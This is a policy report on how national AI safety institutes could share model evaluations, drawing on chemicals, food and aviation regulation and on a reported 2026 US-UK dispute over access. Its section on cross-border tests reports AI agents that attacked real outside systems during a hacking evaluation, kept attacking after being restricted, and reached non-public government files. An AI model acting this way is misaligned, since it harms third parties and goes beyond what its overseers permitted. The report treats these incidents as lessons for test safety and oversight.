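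However, voting on premises is easier to manipulate. Institute 2 believes that the model is capable but not unsafe. If it expects the group to find the model unsafe, it can falsely vote that the model is not capable, which changes the majority on that question and produces the verdict it wants. It would have no reason to lie in a vote on the conclusion.

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* shows that voting on premises is safe from such tactics only if members care about getting the reasons right. If they care only about the outcome, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion are strategically equivalent. In the example, Institutes 2 and 3 could misstate their views on the premises, and the group would then find the model not unsafe, as it would in a vote on the conclusion.

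The partners can make lying harder by requiring each institute to justify its vote with test records. If the model broke into a network in 60 of Institute 2's 100 recorded runs, the institute will struggle to defend a vote that the model can't do this. The partners can also let technical staff vote on the premises, such as whether the model can break into a network, and leave the conclusion to each government. Institute 2's staff would then have less reason to misstate the model's abilities, since their government could still allow its release.

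## What chemicals, food and aviation show about accepting another country's tests

Since 1981, chemicals regulators have shared tests while leaving the final decision to each government. Food and aviation authorities also rely on foreign tests, but on different terms, and disputes over beef and the Boeing 737 MAX show where that reliance can fail.

There are two main kinds of agreement. Under mutual acceptance of data, a country accepts another country's test results but decides for itself how to act on them. Under mutual recognition, it also accepts the other country's approval of a product. Suppose a French laboratory finds that a new pesticide damages rats' livers above a certain dose. Under mutual acceptance of data, Japan can't demand a second rat study, but it may still ban the pesticide. Under mutual recognition, French approval would be enough to allow the pesticide's sale in Japan.

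A country that accepts another's test data has to trust the laboratory, and one that accepts its verdicts also has to trust the regulator, including its independence from the companies it regulates and its choice of risk threshold. Countries A and B, with their thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, could accept each other's data indefinitely. But if Country B recognised Country A's verdicts, it would have to admit every model with a risk between 0.1% and 1%.

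### Chemicals

The central text for chemicals is the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). It requires members to accept foreign test data in their own assessments if the laboratory used the OECD's Test Guidelines and followed its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The guidelines are more than 160 agreed methods for measuring things such as a chemical's effects on health or the residues a pesticide leaves. The OECD has amended them almost every year.

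GLP covers how a laboratory plans, runs and records a study. A named study director is responsible for the whole study and can't delegate that responsibility. The laboratory writes a study plan, keeps the raw data and has a quality assurance programme independent of the people doing the work. These rules matter because the company that wants to sell a chemical often pays for the tests. In the 1970s, US investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had fabricated results for many products already on sale.

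Member governments must also inspect the laboratories and audit individual studies under the OECD's *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques* (1989). Inspectors interview staff and compare the raw data with the report, and they must not have a financial interest in the laboratory. If another member has good reason to doubt a study, it can ask for information about it. According to the Government of Canada, the 1989 act freed members from having to accept data from countries that had not set up such monitoring.

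Other governments then check the inspectors, through an on-site evaluation of each national monitoring programme every ten years. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* (2023) lists seven such visits in 2022, including to South Korea, India and Argentina. A receiving country therefore doesn't have to know anything about a particular foreign laboratory, because it relies on foreign inspectors whose work its own officials or those of other countries have examined.

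All 38 OECD members take part, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. A non-member starts as a provisional participant and becomes a full one after its monitoring programme passes an OECD evaluation. Full participation can cover only some types of product. Argentina's covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), but not medicines.

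Under the 1981 decision, the receiving country still decides what data to require, how to interpret a study and whether a chemical is safe enough to sell. Countries can reach very different verdicts, as they have on the weedkiller atrazine. The EU allows at most 0.1 micrograms of any one pesticide per litre of drinking water, while the US limit for atrazine is 3 micrograms. Water with 1 microgram of atrazine per litre would break the European rule and meet the American one, even if every laboratory measured it correctly. The EU withdrew its approval of atrazine in 2004, but American farmers still use it.

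#### What the system saves

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals cooperation saves governments and industry about €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains that this is €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs. Developers of new industrial chemicals also need 32,702 fewer test animals each year.

The estimate depends on how much foreign data regulators would reject without the programme, which nobody can observe. Based on surveys of industry, the analysts assumed 30% for industrial chemicals and 35% for new pesticides and biocides. The figure also covers the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme, which includes common paperwork formats and computer methods that replace some tests. An earlier estimate, in the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, was about €177 million a year. Nearly half of the increase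 since then came from counting biocides for the first time.

Even if the true savings were only a tenth of the estimate, they would still be more than three times the costs.

### Food

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) 1994 *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* lets each country choose its own "appropriate level" of food safety protection. A country may be stricter than international standards if it has a scientific justification. *Article 5* requires countries to base their measures on a risk assessment. When the evidence is insufficient, a country can take provisional measures, but it must then seek better evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time.

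The agreement also covers equivalence, which lies between accepting data and accepting verdicts. An importing country has to accept a different safety measure if the exporter objectively demonstrates that it achieves the importer's level of protection. Suppose an importer tolerates one illness per million servings of cheese and requires cheesemakers to pasteurise their milk. An exporter uses raw milk but ages its cheese for months, and can show that this causes only 0.8 illnesses per million servings. The importer should admit the cheese, which means it keeps its threshold but stops insisting on pasteurisation. The exporter has to supply the proof and, according to the FAO's copy of the text, give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing.

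#### The beef hormones dispute

The dispute over hormones in beef shows the agreement's limits. American and Canadian farmers use six hormones to make cattle grow faster. The European Community banned their use on its own farms and, from 1989, imports of meat from treated cattle. A joint expert committee of the FAO and the World Health Organization had concluded that the hormones it reviewed were safe if farmers used them properly, and in 1995 the international food standards body adopted standards for five of the six. The US and Canada brought cases at the WTO in 1996.

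In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the Europeans could choose a stricter level of protection than the international standards. They still lost, because no adequate risk assessment supported their ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle. The studies they cited showed a general cancer risk from hormones but didn't examine residues in that meat. The judges also accepted that a government could consider the risk of farmers misusing the hormones, but found that the Europeans hadn't properly assessed it.

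One of the experts who advised the original panel estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens. The Appellate Body gave this little weight because he hadn't based it on his own studies. If he was right, the hormones would eventually have caused about 190 cases in the EU, which had about 190 million women and girls at the time. Two governments could both accept this estimate and still decide differently, because one considers a risk of one in a million negligible and the other won't accept 190 cancers for the sake of cheaper beef.

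The EU kept its ban. In 1999 the WTO authorised the US to impose retaliatory tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada to impose them on a smaller amount. The EU commissioned more research and concluded that one of the hormones, oestradiol, was a carcinogen, which the US and Canada disputed. In 2003 the EU made its ban on oestradiol permanent and the other five bans provisional. In a second case, which ended in 2008, the Appellate Body could not determine whether the revised ban was lawful.

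Under a 2009 deal, the EU let in more high-quality beef from untreated cattle free of duty, and in return the US phased out its tariffs. The ban remains, and the two still disagree about the science. Partners in a joint AI test could likewise compensate each other when neither will change its position. For instance, an importer that refuses a model could offer its developer faster access for a version without the disputed ability.

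### Aviation

Aviation comes closest to mutual recognition. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new design. Other authorities then issue their own approval, called validation, after reviewing as much of the first authority's work as they consider necessary. Under the EU-US agreement, the validating authority does little or no technical review of routine changes and concentrates on features that are new or critical to safety.

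The two sides have nearly the same risk threshold, which helps. Both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as roughly once in a billion flight hours or less often.

Even a large authority has to rely on checks done by others. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that its 800 staff couldn't go through every software analysis that European manufacturers produce, although they had to see and validate everything critical to safety (AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019)). The FAA had delegated much of the checking of Boeing's designs to Boeing's own employees, so EASA's validation of a Boeing aircraft relied partly on Boeing's assessment of its own designs.

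#### The Boeing 737 MAX

One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The table shows when some of the main authorities grounded the 737 MAX and when they cleared it to fly again.

| Authority | Grounded | Cleared to return |
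|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 18 January 2021 |
| US | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The home country was the last of these to ground the aircraft and the first to clear it. The FAA had more information than anyone else. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. After the second, the FAA waited for evidence linking the two crashes before grounding the aircraft, while most other authorities wanted evidence that the crashes were unrelated before letting it keep flying. There was little evidence either way, so this difference in the burden of proof was enough to produce opposite decisions.

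Air safety regulators normally accept each other's assessments without further investigation, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings*. For the 737 MAX, EASA set its own conditions, including an independent design review and a requirement that it approve Boeing's changes itself, without delegating to the FAA (Airline Ratings, *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*). The review went well beyond MCAS. In May 2019 Ky wrote that it would cover the entire flight-control system, including the displays, alerts, air-data systems and autopilot (Insurance Journal, 2019). He admitted that the demand was "not very popular with our American colleagues".

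EASA cleared the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA did. According to its report on the return to service, EASA required new software, rewiring, pilot training and a test flight without passengers before each aircraft flew commercially again. It differed from the FAA on a few points. For example, it let pilots silence a false stall warning by cutting power to the alarm, and it temporarily prohibited using the autopilot for some high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed, at EASA's insistence, to improve the aircraft further.

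The change continued after the crisis. Ky told the European Parliament in January 2021 that EASA had been steadily reducing its involvement in projects the FAA had approved, but had now stopped these reductions. The National reports that EASA would also look more closely at aircraft from Canada and Brazil, whose authorities had no part in certifying the MAX. Lawmakers at the same hearing still questioned whether EASA was independent enough of the FAA, according to Aviation Today (2021).

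EASA could withdraw its trust in the FAA because it already had engineers who certify Airbus aircraft. An authority without such staff would have had to either believe the FAA or wait for someone else's opinion. Similarly, a national AI institute that only reads its partners' reports will have no way to check them when it urgently needs to.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

These arrangements depend on conditions that AI models meet only in part.

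| Condition | Chemicals | Food | Aviation | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Yes | Mostly | Yes; design changes need approval | Only within one version with fixed safeguards |
| Agreed tests | Over 160 guidelines | Yes, for many residues and germs | Yes | Agreed practices for automated tests; few agreed tests of dangerous abilities |
| Accredited laboratories | Yes, with government inspections | Yes | Yes, or approved manufacturers | No common system |
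| Frequent incidents to learn from | Yes, plus animal tests | Yes | Many minor ones, few crashes | Many minor ones, no catastrophe |
| Many producing countries | Yes | Yes | Few for large jets | Few for frontier models |

The most obvious problem, compared with chemicals, is that AI models change. Atrazine is the same molecule in Ohio and in Normandy, and a 1995 study of it still applies. A study of a model may be out of date within weeks, so a country could accept another country's test data only for a stated version of the model. Published weights are more stable, but anyone can retrain them.

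A more fundamental difference from chemicals is that AI models can train on published test questions, so institutes have to keep some tasks secret, which makes it harder for a partner to judge the results. The OECD can publish its chemical testing guidelines because publishing them doesn't change how toxic a pesticide is. The chemicals system still offers a partial answer, because its inspectors already see trade secrets and have to keep them confidential. A foreign inspector could similarly read secret hacking tasks at the institute without taking a copy.

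The food agreement fits AI less well because it assumes that a government can produce a scientific risk assessment. Food authorities can count the people who fell ill after eating a contaminated cheese, but there is no such record for catastrophic misuse of AI. The Europeans lost their case over hormones because their studies were too general, and almost any study of catastrophic misuse would have the same weakness today. A strict rule requiring specific studies would therefore favour release whenever the evidence is poor. The provision for temporary measures suits AI better because it lets a government act before it has enough evidence, as long as it keeps looking for more.

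Equivalence would also be hard to show, because governments haven't said what level of protection they want. Without knowing that level, a developer couldn't show, for example, that checking users' identities protects a country as well as the filter its government asked for.

Aviation resembles AI in having few producers. Most countries buy aircraft from abroad and depend on two or three authorities to examine them, much as most of the Network's members depend on access to American models. When many countries have producers, a country that unfairly rejects others' data risks having its own rejected. Kenya has no frontier developer, so it can't retaliate if the US ignores its findings about Swahili. It would have to rely on the quality of those findings or on allies with larger markets.

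However, it is much easier to learn from incidents in aviation than in AI. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, and investigators publish detailed reports on crashes and many near misses, so a risk estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand would soon become obvious. AI has had many minor incidents and some serious ones involving hacking, so estimates of cyber risk may improve in this way, but estimates of biological risk can't unless there is a disaster. Authorities could also ground every 737 MAX within days, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

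### Proposals for AI

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that the Network's members recognise each other's safety evaluations. It also suggests that institutes specialise, some in incident response and others in technical tests, so that they compete less for scarce staff. But it warns that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could be very harmful if political shifts or diplomatic tensions end the cooperation. The 17-day interruption of the UK institute's early access shows how quickly cooperation could end.

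*Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) is more precise about what to recognise. It proposes several degrees of cooperation on risk thresholds between the EU and the UK. The two sides could research together how to measure and set thresholds, align their methods so that each recognises the other's risk measurements, or only share their methods and research. Recognising a risk measurement goes further than accepting test data, because a risk estimate includes assumptions about attackers and safeguards, as in the example of Governments A and B. If the UK accepted an EU estimate, it would also be accepting the EU's assumptions about criminals in the UK. It would be safer to recognise the test results and the method, and let each side use its own figures for attackers and safeguards.

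*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, like-minded governments that met at the 2024 summit, are the best group to set safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk. It rates the group high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy, since most of the world is absent. For a group that includes China, it suggests less contentious standards, such as plans for responding to incidents.

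The main objection is that the Seoul signatories, which include the EU and the US, have proved less like-minded than the proposal assumed. The UK and Canada, which aim to recognise each other's AI security practices, may have a better chance as a pair.

#### A version of the chemicals system

Mutual acceptance of data looks like the most realistic of these arrangements for AI because it requires the least from governments. Suppose the UK institute tests a model on a simulated network and keeps full records. Canada's institute would accept the result for that version of the model without repeating the test, and the Canadian government would apply its own threshold. In return, inspectors from other members would visit the UK institute and check its reports against the logs of a few tests.

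The OECD's rules for new participants would be useful for joint AI testing. An institute could start as a provisional member, accepting others' results while they evaluate its own work. Others could also accept its results only in certain areas, as they do with Argentina's. For example, they might accept Kenya's results on safeguards in Swahili long before Kenya has staff who can run a hacking test. The OECD's ten-year inspection cycle would be far too slow, because the oldest national institute is only three years old. It would make more sense to inspect each institute every year, or after any major change in its leadership or independence.

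One objection to common test guidelines is that they would take years to write and would be obsolete by the time everyone adopted them. This is a good argument against fixing particular tasks in an agreement, but a weaker one against agreeing on what to record, because an institute can log the model version, the token budget and every attempt for any task.

A more serious objection is that the savings come from dropping the second test, which is what has exposed mistakes so far. If the US had accepted Singapore's first mathematics score in the Network's pilot, the faults in the set-up might have gone unnoticed. An inspector could have found them in the logs, but would have had less reason to look without a second score to compare.

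Partners could repeat a sample of each other's tests. Suppose an institute publishes 20 results a year, and a partner picks 4 at random and repeats them well enough to expose any serious error. If half of the institute's results are wrong, the partner has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If only 2 of the 20 are wrong, the chance falls to about 37%. Spot checks would catch a careless institute fairly reliably but miss many occasional mistakes. When a model's release would be hard to reverse, such as when the developer plans to publish the weights, it would still be worth the money for both institutes to run the full tests.

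## Who may test a model and what may be shared

An institute can repeat a partner's test only if it has access to the model. If the model is unreleased, the developer decides who gets access, because most institutes have no legal power to demand it. The developer's home country can also prevent a test by ordering or asking the developer to keep the model from foreigners. If the UK and Canada wanted to test an unreleased American model together, they would need the cooperation of a company and a government that might have no part in the test.

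This problem doesn't arise when a model's weights are published. In July 2026 the UK institute and the US centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading American models, according to AISI.

### What each level of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how much of a model's inner workings testers can see, what the developer tells them and how much time they get. The table adapts this classification to four common situations.

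| Access | What testers can conclude | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model, and whether a particular jailbreak works | Whether a failure is due to refusal or lack of ability |
| Version without safeguards | Roughly how capable the model is, and how much its safeguards block | Whether better prompts or retraining would bring out more |
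| Developer's internal records | Whether the developer's claims match its own evidence, and what its tests missed | Anything the developer didn't record |
| Weights, or equivalent remote access | Whether the model has abilities that prompting doesn't reveal, and what someone with a copy could make it do | How many people would misuse it |

Suppose testers ask a model 50 questions about dangerous work with pathogens. The public version answers 2 correctly and refuses the rest, while a version without safeguards answers 40 correctly. The results show that the model can answer most of the questions and that its safeguards block most of those answers. If the version without safeguards had also answered only 2 correctly, the safeguards would have much less to block. An institute with access to only the public version couldn't tell these two cases apart.

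A government needs deeper access to a model to rule out a danger than to find a reason to restrict it. Testers who get working instructions for a weapon through the public interface have shown that the model can provide them, but testers who get nothing may just not have found the right prompt.

Even when a model has no safeguards, testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues add that prompting has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning helps testers tell whether it refused a task or tried and failed. Retraining the model on new data gives them a better idea of the most it could do.

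Testers can also learn more from fewer runs if the developer shows them the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the model has a 30% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, testers can read that figure directly. Through the ordinary interface, they might ask 100 times, get 30 correct answers and still have a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 40%. But these probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design, which developers want to keep secret.

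Developers can give testers access to a model's weights without handing over a copy, by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers examine the model remotely or on site. Instead of sharing its internal records, OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. With full transcripts, METR could have checked the quality of OpenAI's tests.

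Short testing periods can limit testers as much as the type of access they get. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release.

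The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from basic access for a minor update to full access for a model with a large jump in ability. Partners in a joint test could record the level of access in their protocol, so that readers don't mistake a week of prompting that found nothing for a thorough search.

### The dispute of 2026

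For most of 2026 the UK institute had unusually good access to American models. In the spring it was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

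By then the US had issued its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its wording, quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI, would also have covered the UK institute's staff.

According to a letter that five senators sent to the administration on 3 August (US Senate, 2026), the government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, and lifted the controls on 30 June. The government had negotiated privately with Anthropic over a security concern that it did not disclose at the time.

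In early September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had the model. Anthropic also announced that only a set of US organisations could use it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that de Zoete added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

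The reasons are less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that unnamed UK officials feared American companies were turning protectionist. The Next Web had not verified the report. The article also says Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US had tested them. An unnamed senior US official spoke to Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

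The US official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, but *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, called it a change. Both could be right if US agencies had usually tested models first but had not previously asked developers to make the British wait. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, so the connection is uncertain.

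On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

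Narayan confirmed that testing was under way, but not that the institute had regained full access. He did not name all the models, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

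The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real interruption may have been longer or shorter, since nobody has published the dates when the institute lost and regained access to each model.

The institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled, published on 1 December, is better evidence of renewed cooperation. The institute plans to test other companies' models in the same way, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is still unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

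### Should the home country test first?

The US official justified going first as a way to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Suppose American hospitals need three weeks to repair the flaws it finds. During those weeks, the model could leak from any organisation that holds it. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, ten organisations bring the total risk to almost 10%. Foreign institutes also often want the version without safeguards, which would do the most damage if it leaked.

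Protecting secrets is another reason. A test may reveal a weakness in a military system, or show what an intelligence agency knows about an adversary's methods. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge. A home country may want to finish such tests before anyone else can work out what it is looking for.

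But both arguments also support testing abroad. British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so they need time to repair it too. The UK has its own secrets, and American testers can't check for weaknesses that only the British know about. The risk of a leak is a weaker argument when American companies already have the model, as they did with Mythos 5.1, although they may not have had a version without safeguards.

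Testing in sequence also takes longer. The US executive order allows up to 30 days of government access. If a foreign institute then took the 20 working days (four weeks) in the EU's Code, the two tests would take up to 58 days, compared with up to 30 if they ran in parallel. A developer eager to launch would probably not wait the extra four weeks, so the foreign institute could test only the public version.

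A country that can lose access at any time will look for alternatives. In their letter, the US senators warn that allies may turn to Chinese models if American ones seem unreliable. They note that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though that doesn't show that any customer switched. In Britain, Narayan has argued for developing more technology at home, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research on how to verify what AI agents have done.

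An independent check would be harder to replace. The US has a stake in its developers' success, its main review covers only hacking, and its threshold is secret. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US would end up reviewing frontier models. The UK institute's results on Astra's unrequested attacks contradicted OpenAI's, and the public might never have learned this if only the US had tested Astra.

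A short, fixed head start would preserve most of the benefits of both approaches. The home country could test the model alone for seven days and then in parallel with its partners, who would get their full four weeks, so the whole process would take 35 days. If the home country found something that needed longer to repair, it could ask for an extension and give its partners at least a classified explanation. This wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to keep foreign testers out altogether, but that government couldn't cite the need to repair its own systems as a justification.

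### What institutes can share

After testing a sensitive model, an institute has to decide who may see what. The Canadian institute's paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends being as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest.

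The paper identifies three kinds of material to withhold, including test questions that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. Instead of publishing these questions, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish harmless artificial examples. They should also keep jailbreak techniques from the public, because attackers could follow a full account.

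Finally, they should hold back part of any test that developers could use for training. They can then use the held-back questions to check whether a model has simply learned the published ones. How much to hold back is an open question, but the paper suggests it may have to be a large share, because developers can generate similar questions from the ones they have seen.

An institute may share with others what it withholds from the public. The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments and Network members, and the developer, which may need every detail of a flaw to fix it. An institute could therefore send a jailbreak to Anthropic and to Japan's institute over a secure channel, and tell the public only that testers got past the safeguards.

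The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also proposes public, expert and private tiers for biology in its *Issue Brief*. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. This is the opposite of the Canadian approach, under which an evaluator needs a reason to withhold a result. The Forum's caution is easier to justify for a pathogen recipe than for a total score, which gives an attacker very little help.

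Testers also have secrets to protect from the developer. When an institute sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them and train the next model on them. *Position* (2025) calls for "mutual privacy", in which neither side has to reveal its secrets, and finds that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. One technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the model can answer the questions without either owner seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

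For a joint test, partners can share sensitive findings in four main forms.

| What an institute shares | What its partner can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Run its own test | The partner needs access to the model |
| Aggregate score | Apply its own threshold | The partner can't check the questions or grading |
| Risk band | Respond quickly without seeing sensitive details | The band depends on the sender's assumptions and cutoffs |
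| Classified report | Check the evidence in detail | The partner can't explain its decision in public |

In the pathogen example, the institute could tell its partner that the model without safeguards answered 40 of 50 questions correctly. A partner with a threshold of 60% would know that the model had crossed it, since even the lower end of the 95% interval is 67%. If the institute reported only that the model was in its top band, "above 50%", the partner couldn't tell whether the model had crossed 60%. The institutes could draw the bands at each country's threshold, but this would reveal the thresholds, and the US would be unlikely to accept that for hacking.

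An aggregate score is therefore usually the most useful thing to share, along with the method, the interval and a description of the questions. A classified report is worth the trouble when a government has to check a surprising result or fix a specific flaw. But a government that restricts a model on classified evidence will face the complaint the US faced in June, that those affected cannot challenge the decision.

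An institute may have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer that limits what it can share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, deliberately withhold others and judge the rest case by case. Institutes would benefit from agreeing on the categories with developers before a test, when nobody knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

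### When a test affects another country

A test can also cause trouble outside the laboratory. In late July 2026 the UK institute (AISI) ran a hacking test in which AI agents began to act against real people and organisations on the internet. On 28 July the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it later disclosed the events in its *Incident Report*. The agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took most of the actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026).

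The institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. It had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists these among the possible causes and reports that the institute quickly declared an incident and ended its tests. In October the institute published an update on its new security measures and the work that remained.

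An agent on the open internet can reach a computer in any country, so a test that is legal where it takes place could break the law elsewhere. Developers' tests carry the same risk. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public files on a government health statistics portal. According to Biometric Update, this happened during testing. A review found that the agent had not seen sensitive personal data.

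The institute that runs a test should be mainly responsible for any damage, because it controls the network, the instructions and the off switch. The developer should share responsibility if it knew that the model tended to attack outside targets and didn't warn the testers. In a divided test, each institute can be responsible for its own part. A pooled test can't be divided this way, so the partners should name one institute with the power to stop the test and the duty to notify any affected country and arrange compensation.

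They should also agree on how fast to notify each other. The UK institute had published its report by 5 August, eight days after it noticed the problem. That is quick for a technical report but too slow for a hospital abroad that needs to check its computers. A phone call to the other country's cybersecurity agency within hours would be more useful, even if the institute didn't yet know exactly what had happened.

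Telling agents to stay within bounds isn't enough, since Astra still completed some simulated attacks after the UK institute restricted it to a list of local systems. A safer default is to block all internet connections except those on an approved list and have someone watch the traffic. This makes some tests less realistic, because a real attacker could look up information or download tools. The partners could copy the necessary websites onto a closed network and accept that the result may understate what the model can do.

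More runs also raise the risk of an incident. If agents acted against outsiders in 8% of runs, as they did in July, a 100-run test under the same conditions would almost certainly produce at least one such incident. Partners who need that many runs for a clear result should secure the network first.

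## Institutions for shared assessment

Before two institutes test a model together, their governments have to agree on who gets access, who can stop the test and who warns other countries if something goes wrong. The two governments can write these terms into a bilateral agreement, or all ten members of the Network can adopt them together. Governments and companies can also commit to them in a public declaration, and some leaders want to create a new international body. The table compares these four arrangements as they stood in December 2026.

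| Arrangement | Members | Access to unreleased models | Power to set thresholds | When members disagree | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership between two countries | Two governments | Through each partner's own agreements with developers | Only if both agree | Each decides for itself | None; either can stop cooperating |
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Only through its members | None | They record an open question | None |
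| Public declaration | Any government or company that signs | Developers promise some, "where appropriate" | None so far | Each government keeps its own standards | Bad publicity |
| Proposed international body | Potentially all UN members | Depends on the treaty | Perhaps, for calling a meeting | They meet | Depends on the treaty |

### Partnerships between two countries

The UK and the US signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, when their institutes were a few months old. They planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model and agreed to explore staff exchanges. The institutes soon began testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well, and were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3. But the memorandum has no legal force, so the UK had no binding commitment to invoke two months later, when the White House reportedly asked developers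 to withhold new models from the UK institute.

The UK and the US had planned a test, but the UK-Canada partnership of October 2026 is vaguer about testing. According to the Cabinet Office, the British and Canadian institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, but will only explore "coordinated evaluation activities" and staff exchanges.

The UK and Canada are more ambitious and want interoperable standards that would let each country recognise appropriate security practices. Work done under one country's standard would also count under the other's. For example, the UK might require a developer to log every attempt in a hacking test, and Canada might also want the model's settings and the grading instructions. If they agreed on one set of records that satisfied both, the developer would only have to produce it once, and each government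 could still draw its own conclusions.

The partners will share sensitive findings through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. They won't have to build a secure system, and their agencies have decades of practice in protecting each other's secrets. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance, and intelligence agencies usually need the sender's consent before they pass a report to a third country. If the UK sent Canada a jailbreak this way, Canada would usually need the UK's consent to forward it to Japan, whose hospitals might be just as vulnerable.

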